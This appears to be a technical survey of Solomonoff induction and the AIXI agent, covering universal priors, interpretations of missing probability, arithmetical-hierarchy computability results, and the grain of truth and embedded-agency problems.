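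As in Sunehag and Hutter's construction, the first bits of the input determine which machine U imitates. If every program that produces output starts with a self-delimiting codeword for some machine T_i, the probability that U's output begins with x is the sum, over all i, of 2^(−length of T_i's codeword) times the probability that T_i's output begins with x. This sum is a Bayesian mixture, and a program can compute its weights exactly from the codeword lengths.

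Wood and colleagues also prove the converse: every mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures with positive lower semicomputable weights is the output distribution of some universal machine. Such weights may keep rising, but the length of a codeword is fixed, so we add codewords as a weight rises. Suppose the shortest known program for i falls from 12 bits to 10. The complexity weight then rises from 1/4096 to 4/4096, an increase of 2^(−11) + 2^(−12). We keep the old codeword for T_i and reserve two new ones, of 11 and 12 bits, which brings the total weight of its codewords to 4/4096.

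Earlier work showed only that the machine and mixture definitions of the universal prior agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues show that the two definitions give exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value at the empty string, which is always 1 for a machine. Estimable and lower semicomputable weights therefore also give the same set. Any mixture with complexity weights equals one whose weights a program can compute exactly, over a list in which hypotheses appear more than once.

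Some dominant semimeasures do not come from a universal machine. Wood and colleagues give an example in which 0 and 1 have probability exactly 1/2 each, and every longer string has half its probability under a given dominant semimeasure. This example loses no probability at the first step, so it cannot come from a universal machine, which loses some at every string. At a string of length n, the fraction a universal machine loses is at least proportional to 2^(−K(n)). The example still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the usual convergence results apply to it.

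### Occam's razor

Advocates of Solomonoff's theory often use M to justify Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. M gives a string a higher probability if it has shorter programs, and M's predictions converge to the truth for every computable source. Sterkenburg objects to attributing this convergence to a preference for simplicity, because the proof needs only dominance, which doesn't depend on how one writes M down. Wood and colleagues agree that dominance is enough for convergence, and leave open whether the priors from universal machines have any further advantage.

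The connection with short programs also depends on fair coin flips. Sterkenburg's 2015 paper shows that one can replace them with bits from any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The universal machines as a group still produce the same set of priors, provided that every machine's codewords have positive probability. If a coin lands on 1 in 90% of flips, the program 1111111111 has a probability of about 35% and the program 0 has 10%, so the longer program contributes more.

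Sterkenburg also proves that a machine that isn't universal can produce M from fair coin flips. For any constant c, some string's shortest program on that machine is more than c bits longer than its shortest program on a given universal machine. This is possible because a string can get its probability from many long programs instead of a few short ones. For example, 1,024 programs of 20 bits contribute as much as one program of 10 bits.

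The coding theorem supports a weak form of Occam's razor. All lower semicomputable weights are at most a constant times 2^(−K), so none of them can favour complex hypotheses indefinitely. But this bound holds even for weights chosen without regard to simplicity, so it is not a reason to prefer weights based on complexity. The constant also allows any finite number of complex hypotheses to receive the largest weights.

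### Changing the machine

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant. If a c-bit prefix makes machine U imitate machine V, then every program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most c. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain why the choice of machine is mostly harmless for prediction. On a computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes this bound by at most a constant.

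The constant can still matter for a particular set of data. For any million-bit string, some universal machine prints it from a very short program. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two machines give the same string can be any size. Leike and Hutter similarly point out that if a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the theory does not guarantee fewer than m errors.

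This invariance does not hold for agents. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that uses a universal prior over environments and chooses actions to maximise its expected future rewards. An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations, along with rewards between 0 and 1.

The "indifference prior" makes every action look equally good to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose there are two possible actions, 0 and 1. The universal machine that defines the prior uses the first m bits of its random program as a mask, and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1 before passing it to the simulated environment. Since the mask is random, the environment receives a fair coin flip whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward.

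The "dogmatic prior" is designed to keep the agent following any chosen computable policy π. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The prior assigns weight 1/2 to this environment and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number, and it is still a universal mixture.

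With ε = 0.01, the agent initially considers the punishing environment about 99% likely. Following π can't change this, because ξ and the punishing environment make the same predictions for an agent that follows π. Deviating has an expected value of less than 0.01, since it yields a reward only in the other 1% of cases. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. For example, if π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, it earns an average reward of 1/3, so the agent keeps following it even though random guessing would earn 1/2.

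The dogmatic prior predicts almost as well as ξ. It is at least 0.005 times ξ on every history, so its total loss exceeds ξ's by at most 7.7 bits. A sequence predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, and hypotheses that were wrong about that symbol lose weight. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so a false belief about other actions can last forever. AIXI still learns to predict the value of what it does, but it may never find out that other actions would have been better.

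Leike and Hutter draw a similar conclusion about a measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which is an agent's expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if it uses a different one. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some universal prior gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

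One possible remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine is used. But Leike and Hutter point out that the agent must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Complexity weights do not protect against a bad prior, because complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, and some universal machine makes the dogmatic environment simple. One would also need a reason to prefer a particular machine. Markus Müller looked for one in a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they can simulate each other, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can simulate a chosen reference machine with a short introductory program, and that the reference machine can simulate with an equally short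 one. Leike and Hutter reply that this only shifts the choice to the reference machine. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, they calculate that the bad machine needs an introductory program of at most 7 bits to simulate the good one.

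## How a prior with missing probability makes predictions

After the string x, the universal prior M gives the next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x). A program can approximate both M(xa) and M(x) from below, but it can't approximate their ratio from below. The ratios for all possible next symbols sum to less than 1, so anyone who predicts with M has to decide what the remainder means.

### Ratios of rising estimates

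Suppose the programs found so far contribute 0.2 to M(x), and those that go on to print the symbol a contribute 0.15 to M(xa). The estimated probability of a is 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. The search next finds more programs that print x, none of which has printed another symbol yet. The estimate of M(x) rises to 0.4, and the ratio falls to 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. Later, some of these programs print a, which raises the estimate of M(xa) to 0.3 and the ratio to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The ratio has fallen and risen, although neither estimate fell. It still converges because both estimates converge and M(x) is greater than zero, so M's predictions are limit computable.

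One could get guaranteed lower bounds on the ratio M(xa)/M(x) by dividing a lower bound on M(xa) by an upper bound on M(x). Subtracting the lower bounds for all other strings of the same length from 1 gives an upper bound on M(x). Suppose M(x) = 0.4, M(xa) = 0.3, and M has lost 0.2 of the total probability at the length of x. The upper bounds on M(x) then never fall below 0.6, so the lower bounds on the ratio never exceed 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, although the true value is 0.75.

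Leike and Hutter proved that no cleverer method works, and Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof. Suppose that a program could approximate M's predictions from below. We use it to bound the probability of another 1 after 1, 11, 111 and so on, all in parallel, until one of the bounds passes 1/2. This must happen because M learns the sequence of all 1s. We then write a 0 after that run of 1s, and M gives this 0 a probability below 1/2. We continue with 1s until a bound passes 1/2 again, write another 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it, but M gives a probability below 1/2 to each of its infinitely many 0s, so the program can't exist. The construction doesn't work with M's actual estimates because a ratio of 0.75 may later fall to 0.375, so an estimate above 1/2 doesn't guarantee that M gives a 0 a probability below 1/2.

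M is therefore a lower semicomputable semimeasure whose conditionals, the next-symbol probabilities given the history, are not lower semicomputable. Wyeth and colleagues showed that machines that sample the next symbol produce only lower semicomputable conditionals, which a program can approximate from below. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that such machines cover all computable measures but only some of the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The class these machines cover has no dominant member. Sterkenburg's argument uses only the fact that M dominates every computable measure, so it applies to any other semimeasure that does.

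*Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* contains a theorem that among the conditional probabilities P(x|y) that a program can approximate from below, one dominates all the others. This does not conflict with the point above, because the theorem concerns a single object x given some information y. If we use its mixture to predict one symbol after another, each hypothesis keeps the same weight at every step, whatever the earlier symbols were. A hypothesis with weight 1/8 then guarantees an excess loss of at most 3 bits per symbol, instead of 3 bits in total.

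### Putnam's objection and the replies

Levin's larger class was supposed to satisfy both of Putnam's requirements, since M dominates the class and belongs to it. Sterkenburg objects that M belongs to it only as an assignment of probabilities to strings. A prediction method maps a history to probabilities for the next symbol, and M's mapping is not lower semicomputable. If a method must be approximable from below to count as possible, then M does not give a possible prediction method, and being a universal prior is not enough to make it a universal predictor.

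One reply is to count all predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures as possible methods. M's predictor is then among them, and its total loss exceeds that of any other by at most a constant. Sterkenburg finds this an unnatural description of the methods people could use. The definition is consistent, but the only evident reason for choosing it is that it includes M's predictor. Allowing all limit-computable predictors would be more natural, but no predictor in that class does nearly as well as each of the others.

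Another reply is that M is an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Solomonoff called it "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. For this purpose it may be enough that M's predictions are limit computable, because a program can then improve its approximations by running longer. Sterkenburg answers that every computable predictor is already an approximation to some universal predictor. One can choose a universal machine that reaches a program for the predictor early on, and stop the search before it reaches any others. The advice to approximate M therefore excludes no computable predictor unless someone also gives a reason to prefer a particular machine.

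Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) connects two problems with M, its incomputability and its dependence on the choice of universal machine. Defenders of M say that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run because the predictions converge, and that incomputability doesn't matter because M has computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers are incompatible because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as M. Sterkenburg adds that the predictions of two approximations may never converge, even on data from a computable source. A defender can still give either answer alone, but that leaves the other problem unsolved.

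A third reply is to give up the claim that M does as well as any possible method, and claim only that it converges to the truth for every computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that these sources cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment", given the Church–Turing thesis. But that thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules, and Sterkenburg notes that the further claim that nature itself is computable is hard to assess. He also asks why anyone who no longer requires computability would prefer M to a mixture over the computable measures alone, whose predictions sum to 1.

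According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), M makes at most about 1.4 times as many errors on a computable sequence as there are bits in a program that generates it. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is fewer than 1,400 errors over an infinite sequence. However, the probability that M assigns to the correct symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

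### Missing probability as the end of the sequence

Let M(x) = 0.4, M(x0) = 0.1 and M(x1) = 0.2. After x, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.1/0.4 = 25% and 1 with probability 0.2/0.4 = 50%. The remaining 25% is the missing probability at x, 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1, divided by M(x).

The most literal reading is that the sequence ends after x with probability 25%. Levin's thesis, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, already treats these semimeasures as ordinary probability distributions over finite and infinite sequences together, since a machine may print a finite output and then stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one such distribution. This distribution assigns the probability missing at x, which is 0.1 in the example, to the finite sequence x itself.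 Under this reading, a machine that stops printing represents the hypothesis that the source stops producing symbols.

Sterkenburg objects to reading the missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends, because the theory is supposed to apply to anything one can encode as a sequence of bits. If the sequence could really end, one could encode the end too, for example with a marker followed by endless 0s. A hypothesis could then predict the end explicitly, and nobody would have to infer it from a machine that stops printing. This reading also changes the original problem, which was to predict a sequence that never ends.

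For an infinite sequence drawn from a computable measure, how we interpret the missing probability eventually makes no difference to predictions. With probability 1, M's probabilities for the next symbol converge to the true ones, which sum to 1, so the missing fraction shrinks to zero. The interpretation matters more for agents, because predictions about what follows an action the agent never takes may keep their missing probability forever.

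Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment produces nothing more. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 still receives a reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). If the missing probability means that the interaction ends, this agent's expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so action 1 is better.

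Wyeth and Hutter describe work in which Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpret missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. That work shows that death is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever, so an agent whose rewards are all negative prefers to die. Wyeth and Hutter call this interpretation the mainstream view, but they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

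### Solomonoff's normalisation

Solomonoff removed the missing probability by rescaling the predictions at every step so that they sum to 1. The normalised prior gives the empty string probability 1, and then

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ_b M(xb), with the sum running over all symbols b.

In the example, M(x0) and M(x1) sum to 0.3, so the predictions become 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for 0 and 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 for 1. A 1 is still twice as likely as a 0, since both probabilities have grown by the same factor.

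The main argument for normalisation is that it never increases the log-loss. At each step, Solomonoff divides by the sum of the M(xb) instead of by M(x). The sum is no greater than M(x), so the probability of every symbol stays the same or rises. Multiplying the predictions along a string gives M_norm(x) ≥ M(x) for every x. M_norm therefore dominates everything that M dominates, with constants at least as good. If the next bit in the example is a 1, M loses 1 bit and M_norm loses about 0.58 bits.

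The normalised prior M_norm can also learn certain predictable bits scattered through an uncomputable sequence where M fails. Leike's thesis describes another difference, involving the philosopher Jean Nicod's principle that seeing a black raven should make one more confident that all ravens are black. On a computable sequence, a black raven would lower the probability M assigns to this hypothesis at infinitely many time steps, but would lower M_norm's at most finitely often. Leike does not count this against M, because he considers Nicod's principle false in general.

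After normalization, a program can no longer approximate the probabilities of whole strings from below, because a measure that can be approximated this way is estimable, and no estimable measure dominates all the others. Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts a limit-computable measure would not prefer a mixture over all limit-computable measures. Hutter's results suggest an answer, since M_norm is limit computable and that mixture is not.

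There is more than one way to remove the missing probability. M(x) includes programs that print x and perhaps a few more symbols before they fall silent. Gács's measure mixture, written M̄, leaves these programs out and counts only those that never stop printing:

M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy), with the sum running over all strings y of length n, and n going to infinity.

The empty string then has a probability below 1, and multiplying every probability by the same constant corrects this. Suppose that in the example all the programs that contribute to M(x0) continue forever, while half of the probability of x1 comes from programs that stop later. M̄ gives x0 and x1 a probability of 0.1 each, so the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Solomonoff's method instead gives 1/3 and 2/3, because it accounts only for the programs that stop immediately after x.

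Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. Solomonoff's method ignores a hypothesis at any step where that hypothesis makes no prediction. This is a practical way to combine predictors, but it gives little information about what will happen if none of them is right. For the agent with two actions, the method raises the probability of a reward of 2 from 1/2 to 1. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 2, so it becomes the better choice. Reflective oracles also assign the missing probability to symbols, but by a different rule.

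### Missing probability as ignorance

One can also leave the missing probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a program that prints nothing more may simply have stopped being useful as a predictor. On this view, the semimeasure represents a set of probability measures, which the theory of imprecise probability calls a credal set. The set contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. If we take M(x) = 0.4 as fixed, the missing 0.1 can go to x0, to x1, or partly to each. The probability that the next bit is 0 can therefore be anywhere from 25% to 50%, a range that includes Solomonoff's 1/3.

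Supporters of imprecise probability recommend such sets when the truth may not be among the hypotheses, because a single distribution would then imply more knowledge than anyone has. But an agent that uses a set needs a rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value which, for the semimeasures used here, gives the lowest expected utility over all measures in the set.

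For the agent with two actions, the worst case after the environment stops responding is a reward of 1 at every later step, because 1 is the smallest reward. If the failure occurs at step t, these rewards are worth 2^(1−t) in total, and the failure has probability 2^(−t). Summing over all possible failure steps adds 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 to the earlier 2/3. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which is more than the 1 from action 1. This pessimistic rule therefore recommends action 2, whereas interpreting missing probability as death favors action 1. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst case would be zero reward forever, and action 2 would again be worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case and death interpretations always give the same value when the rewards are non-negative and include 0.

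They also show that the worst-case value can be easier to compute. If the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the agent and environment together define a lower semicomputable semimeasure, then the worst-case value is lower semicomputable too. As an approximation includes more of the environment's possible behavior, actual outcomes replace worst cases, and these outcomes are at least as good. If missing probability instead means death and some rewards are negative, a newly included outcome can be worse than an early end, so the estimate may fall.

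This doesn't establish that the worst-case rule is right. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone gives no reason for pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead. They describe their analysis as exploratory.

### How hard the predictions are to compute

Leike and Hutter place each version of the prior in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks a function f by what it takes to establish that f(x) > q for a given fraction q. Level Σ⁰₁ contains the lower semicomputable functions, for which a finite search confirms that f(x) > q whenever it is true. Level Δ⁰₂ contains the limit-computable functions. At level Π⁰₂, the statement f(x) > q has the form "for every n there is a k such that …", followed by a condition that a program can check. A program with a halting oracle can approximate these functions from above. Level Δ⁰₃ contains the functions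 that such a program can approximate with guesses that converge but may rise and fall.

| Quantity | Level | Why it is no harder | Why it is no easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Σ⁰₁, not estimable | Adding 2^(−length) for each program found to print x gives rising estimates | An estimable M would fail on a computable sequence |
| Prediction M(xa)/M(x) | Δ⁰₂, with no approximation from below or above | Both estimates converge, and M(x) > 0 | Sterkenburg's sequence rules out rising estimates. Falling ones would multiply to give falling estimates of M(x), which would make M estimable |
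| M_norm(x) and its predictions | Δ⁰₂, with no approximation from below or above | They come from M by sums, products and division by positive numbers | The probabilities sum to 1, so an approximation from either side would make them estimable |
| M̄(x) | Π⁰₂, and not Δ⁰₂ for some universal machines | It is the limit of falling sums, each of which has rising estimates | A limit-computable M̄ would identify the programs that halt on every input |
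| Predictions from M̄, and M̄ rescaled | Δ⁰₃, and for some universal machines not approximable from one side even with a halting oracle | They are ratios of values of M̄, and these are positive | The rescaled M̄ sums to 1, so an approximation from one side would make M̄ limit computable |

Normalisation makes the probabilities of whole strings harder to compute, but M's predictions were already only limit computable, as are M_norm's. M and M_norm meet Leike and Hutter's requirement that any ideal model be limit computable, but M̄ does not meet it for at least one universal machine.

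The proof for M̄ uses a specially built universal machine. For every number n, the machine has a program of weight 2^(−(n+2)) that prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program number n on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. It prints another 0 each time a run halts, so its output is infinite only if program number n halts on every input. Every other program on the machine has two equally weighted versions, one of which swaps the 0s and 1s in the output. M̄ therefore gives the string of n + 1 ones and a zero exactly 2^(−(n+2)) more than the string of n + 1 zeros and a one if program number n halts on every input, and gives them equal amounts if it does not. For n = 3, the difference is either 1/32 or zero. If a program's guesses at M̄ converged, the difference between its guesses for the two strings would eventually stay near the correct value for each n. The set of programs that halt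 on every input would then be limit computable, which it is not.

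## Whether a universal agent must belong to its own hypothesis class

AIXI, the agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No such environment can contain a second AIXI, because AIXI is too hard to compute. The loss bounds for prediction still hold despite this omission, but the known guarantees about actions do not. Theorists disagree about how much that matters.

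### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment ν by the probability ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) of the percepts when the agent takes the listed actions. ν assigns no probability to the actions, which the double bar marks as given. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. AIXI's prior ξ is the weighted mixture of all such environments that a program can approximate from below.

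The reward at step t counts with a weight γ_t, and these weights have a finite sum. If only two steps remained, AIXI would choose the action a₁ that attains

max over a₁ of Σ_e₁ max over a₂ of Σ_e₂ ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) · (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂).

The formula takes a maximum over actions because the agent chooses them, and a sum over percepts because it does not. The second maximum comes after the first sum because the agent sees e₁ before choosing a₂. AIXI extends this calculation to an infinite future.

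### Endings and ties

By default, AIXI does not meet Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal model be limit computable, for two reasons.

Hutter's original definition of expected reward counts only histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then zeros forever. An agent that knows this environment and uses this definition takes the second action, because the reward of 1 belongs to a history that stops. The definition also makes values hard to compute, for the same reason that M̄ is harder to compute than M.

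Leike and Hutter instead multiply each reward by the probability of receiving it, whether or not the environment ends later. Since rewards are never negative, including more future steps never lowers the total. The value is then a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below, so it is limit computable, like M's predictions.

Exact ties between actions are the other obstacle. A program might estimate the values of two actions at 0.61 and 0.60, then at 0.602 and 0.604, then at 0.6003 and 0.6001. If both true values are 0.6, the action that looks better may keep changing forever. A rule such as "take action 1 in a tie" doesn't help, because no finite stage of the approximation shows that the values are equal.

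Leike and Hutter prove that breaking ties may not be limit computable, even for an agent that knows its environment. In their example, action 2 gives a certain reward of 1. Action 1 gives the same reward with a probability that depends on program n. This probability is the sum of 1/2 if the program halts on input 0, 1/4 if it halts on input 1, 1/8 if it halts on input 2, and so on. Action 1 is therefore worth 1 if the program halts on every input, and less than 1 otherwise. An agent that prefers action 1 in ties takes it exactly when program n halts on every input, and the set of such programs is not limit computable.

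An agent that accepts a small loss avoids the problem. If program n halts on the first 20 inputs, the two actions differ in value by less than one millionth, so either is acceptable. A program can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than a fixed margin. As the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching, and its final choice is within that margin of the best. If the first margin is small enough and the margin is halved at each later step of the interaction, the total loss stays below any chosen ε. Leike and Hutter prove that such an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine, provided that every reward counts.

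| Agent with an infinite future | Exactly optimal actions | ε-optimal actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | At most Δ⁰₄, one level above Δ⁰₃, and not limit computable for some universal machines | At most Δ⁰₃, and not limit computable for some universal machines |
| AIXI, counting every reward | At most Δ⁰₃, with limit computability neither proved nor excluded | Limit computable |
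| An agent that knows its environment, if the environment never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

These results are weaker for AIXI than for agents in general. The argument about programs that halt on every input concerns one known environment, so it does not show that ties prevent exact AIXI from being limit computable when every reward counts. The proof for the original definition uses specially built universal machines. Leike and Hutter prove only one lower bound for all universal machines, which is that AIXI is not computable.

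### A world with another AIXI in it

To prove this bound, suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. We could then build an environment μ that runs the program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and 1 at every step after the first deviation. Since μ is computable, it has some weight in AIXI's mixture, say one millionth.

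AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so it receives only zeros and learns to expect them. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, the value AIXI expects from continuing falls towards zero, eventually below one millionth. But μ has assigned probability 1 to every percept so far, so its weight is still at least one millionth. Since a deviation earns 1 forever under μ, deviating is worth at least one millionth, which is more than continuing. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction, so no program can compute that policy.

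An environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the hypothesis class. Suppose the environment passes the first agent's actions to the second as percepts and reports the second agent's actions back. This environment never ends and its probabilities sum to 1, so it is a measure. Every lower semicomputable measure is estimable, so if this one were lower semicomputable, a program could compute how AIXI responds to any series of percepts, which is impossible.

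For some universal machines, the ε-optimal agent is outside the class too. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture in which the agent sometimes chooses between a safe reward of 1/2 and a reward of 1 that it gets only if a certain program halts. The mixture gives this choice enough weight that the wrong action falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. An agent whose actions are always within 1/9 of the optimum would therefore have to choose correctly every time, and its choices would solve the halting problem.

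### Stronger oracles move the gap

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why a universal predictor falls outside its own hypothesis class. The predictor must produce a prediction even if one of its hypotheses runs forever, so it needs a halting oracle. That oracle can decide halting only for machines that don't have a halting oracle themselves.

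We could let the environments use a halting oracle too. The larger class would include worlds that contain the limit-computable version of AIXI, because a program with a halting oracle can compute that agent's actions. But an agent that mixes over the larger class needs a stronger oracle. The argument with μ applies again, with oracle programs in place of ordinary ones, so the new agent is outside the new class. The same happens at every higher level.

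Fallenstein and colleagues also consider a weaker oracle, which returns a program's output if the program halts and may return either 0 or 1 if it runs forever. A predictor using this oracle would always get an answer, but the oracle leads to a contradiction when a program queries it for the program's own output and returns the opposite. The program always halts, because the oracle always answers, so the oracle would have to return the program's true output, which is the opposite of whatever the oracle returns. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction by randomising their answers.

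### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists encountered the same difficulty with players who learn about each other. In a repeated game, each player's environment includes the other players, who also form beliefs and act on them. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which in the simplest case means giving positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies for which such beliefs are consistent with everyone playing optimally.

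Wyeth and colleagues state the property for a class of strategies and a class of games. It has to hold for every player, for every game in the class, and whichever strategies from the class the other players use. There are two conditions:

- The player's prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the environment the player actually faces.
- Some strategy that maximises the player's expected reward under this prior is in the class of strategies.

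Either condition is easy to meet alone. A prior can give positive weight to every strategy in any countable class, but the best response to that prior may be outside the class. If we add the best response, the prior must also give it positive weight, which changes the prior and may create a new best response. A class containing only one equilibrium strategy for each player meets both conditions, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy positive weight.

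In Kalai and Lehrer's own example, two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always gives a player a better result in the current round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of grim-trigger strategies. Each cooperates until a chosen round or until either player defects, and then defects forever. One strategy in the class never defects first.

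The class contains a best response to any weighting of these strategies. After any defection, the player knows that the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before then, both players have always cooperated, and the player only has to choose when to defect first. A patient player who is almost certain that the opponent will first defect in round 10 should defect in round 9, and the class contains a strategy that does this. But the example covers only one known game, and the players never consider an opponent who forgives a defection or alternates between moves.

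### What the impossibility theorems exclude

John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 concern repeated games in which no player has a move that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does, and in which it is an advantage to see the opponent's move first. As Wyeth and colleagues present the result, no class of strategies for such a game can have all four of these properties:

- Learnability: the players learn to predict each other.
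- Caution and symmetry: the class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as renaming the moves.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies illustrates why these conditions conflict. Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Suppose player 1 uses a nearly best response from the class. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves player 1 would make with probability above some threshold, say 5%. By caution and symmetry, it also contains an opponent who always shows the opposite side from that strategy. If player 1 learns to predict this opponent, a nearly best response would match almost every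 time. But player 1 shows the losing side more than 5% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that its response is nearly best.

The theorem does not apply to the grim-trigger example, because defecting is always the better move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It also allows classes that lack one of the four properties. The class that Wyeth and colleagues build with a reflective oracle lacks purity, because it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic member can follow in this way.

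Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a different result in 2001, for games in which each player's payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. For almost all such changes, the players neither learn to predict each other nor approach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and after the random changes an exact tie has probability zero. The players therefore choose deterministically. If they could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch, so at least one of them fails to predict the other or to act on the prediction.

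Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result by restricting games and strategies. Their class is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers. The reflective oracle also influences the exact probabilities in the players' beliefs and can make two actions exactly equal in value. Neither point shows that players would learn to predict each other if their payoffs varied as Foster and Young assume.

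### The case for membership

Fallenstein and colleagues regard Solomonoff induction and AIXI as the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning in the real world. They consider it a fundamental flaw that AIXI's environments cannot contain several equally powerful reasoners, since the real world can.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and can hold every possible version of it in mind. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. They also argue that other agents create a worse problem than ordinary ignorance. If builders read a map of the road they are working on and always build something else, every map they read will be wrong. In games between players who try to outguess each other, the assumption that everyone's beliefs include the truth can be inconsistent, whereas in ordinary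 learning it is at worst unrealistic.

If the truth is not among the hypotheses, their weights may swing back and forth forever, the stated probabilities may not match the observed frequencies, and estimates of averages or causes may be badly wrong. A simple case shows the first two problems. Suppose a predictor considers only two coins, one that lands on 1 a third of the time and one that does so two thirds of the time, while the real coin is fair. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of the second coin, and each 0 halves them. The odds therefore follow a random walk, which will pass 1,000 to 1 in each direction infinitely often, so the predictor is often nearly certain of one false hypothesis and later of the other. Yet if it started with equal weights, its total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit.

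Demski and Garrabrant accept that this bound holds even if the truth isn't in the class. They therefore don't think AIXI has to assume that the world is computable, since it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in any world. But the existing results about how well it acts all assume that the true environment has positive weight, and it is unknown whether AIXI acts well without this assumption.

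The prediction bound is also less helpful when the opponent is another AIXI. It compares AIXI with computable predictors, and none of them can predict AIXI's choices in every situation. If they all predict an opponent badly, AIXI may too.

### The case against membership

An anonymous specialist on AIXI argues that an agent need not belong to its own hypothesis class to understand damage to its own hardware. Critics had argued that AIXI could not learn that it can die, and might drop an anvil on its own computer as an experiment. The specialist replies that death makes no real difference to the formalism. The end of all observations is equivalent to seeing "black" forever with a fixed reward, and a program can produce that sequence, so AIXI considers it possible. AIXI might still drop the anvil before learning that anvils are dangerous, but so might any other learner.

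A similar answer applies to changes in the hardware. Suppose that after step 718 a fault makes the robot move its left arm whenever AIXI chooses to move the right. This is a different computable environment, and AIXI can learn it from what it observes. AIXI cannot completely understand its own workings. The specialist suspects, without a proof, that no agent can, and considers it enough to learn how percepts depend on actions. If a change follows no computable rule, neither AIXI nor a computable agent can learn it.

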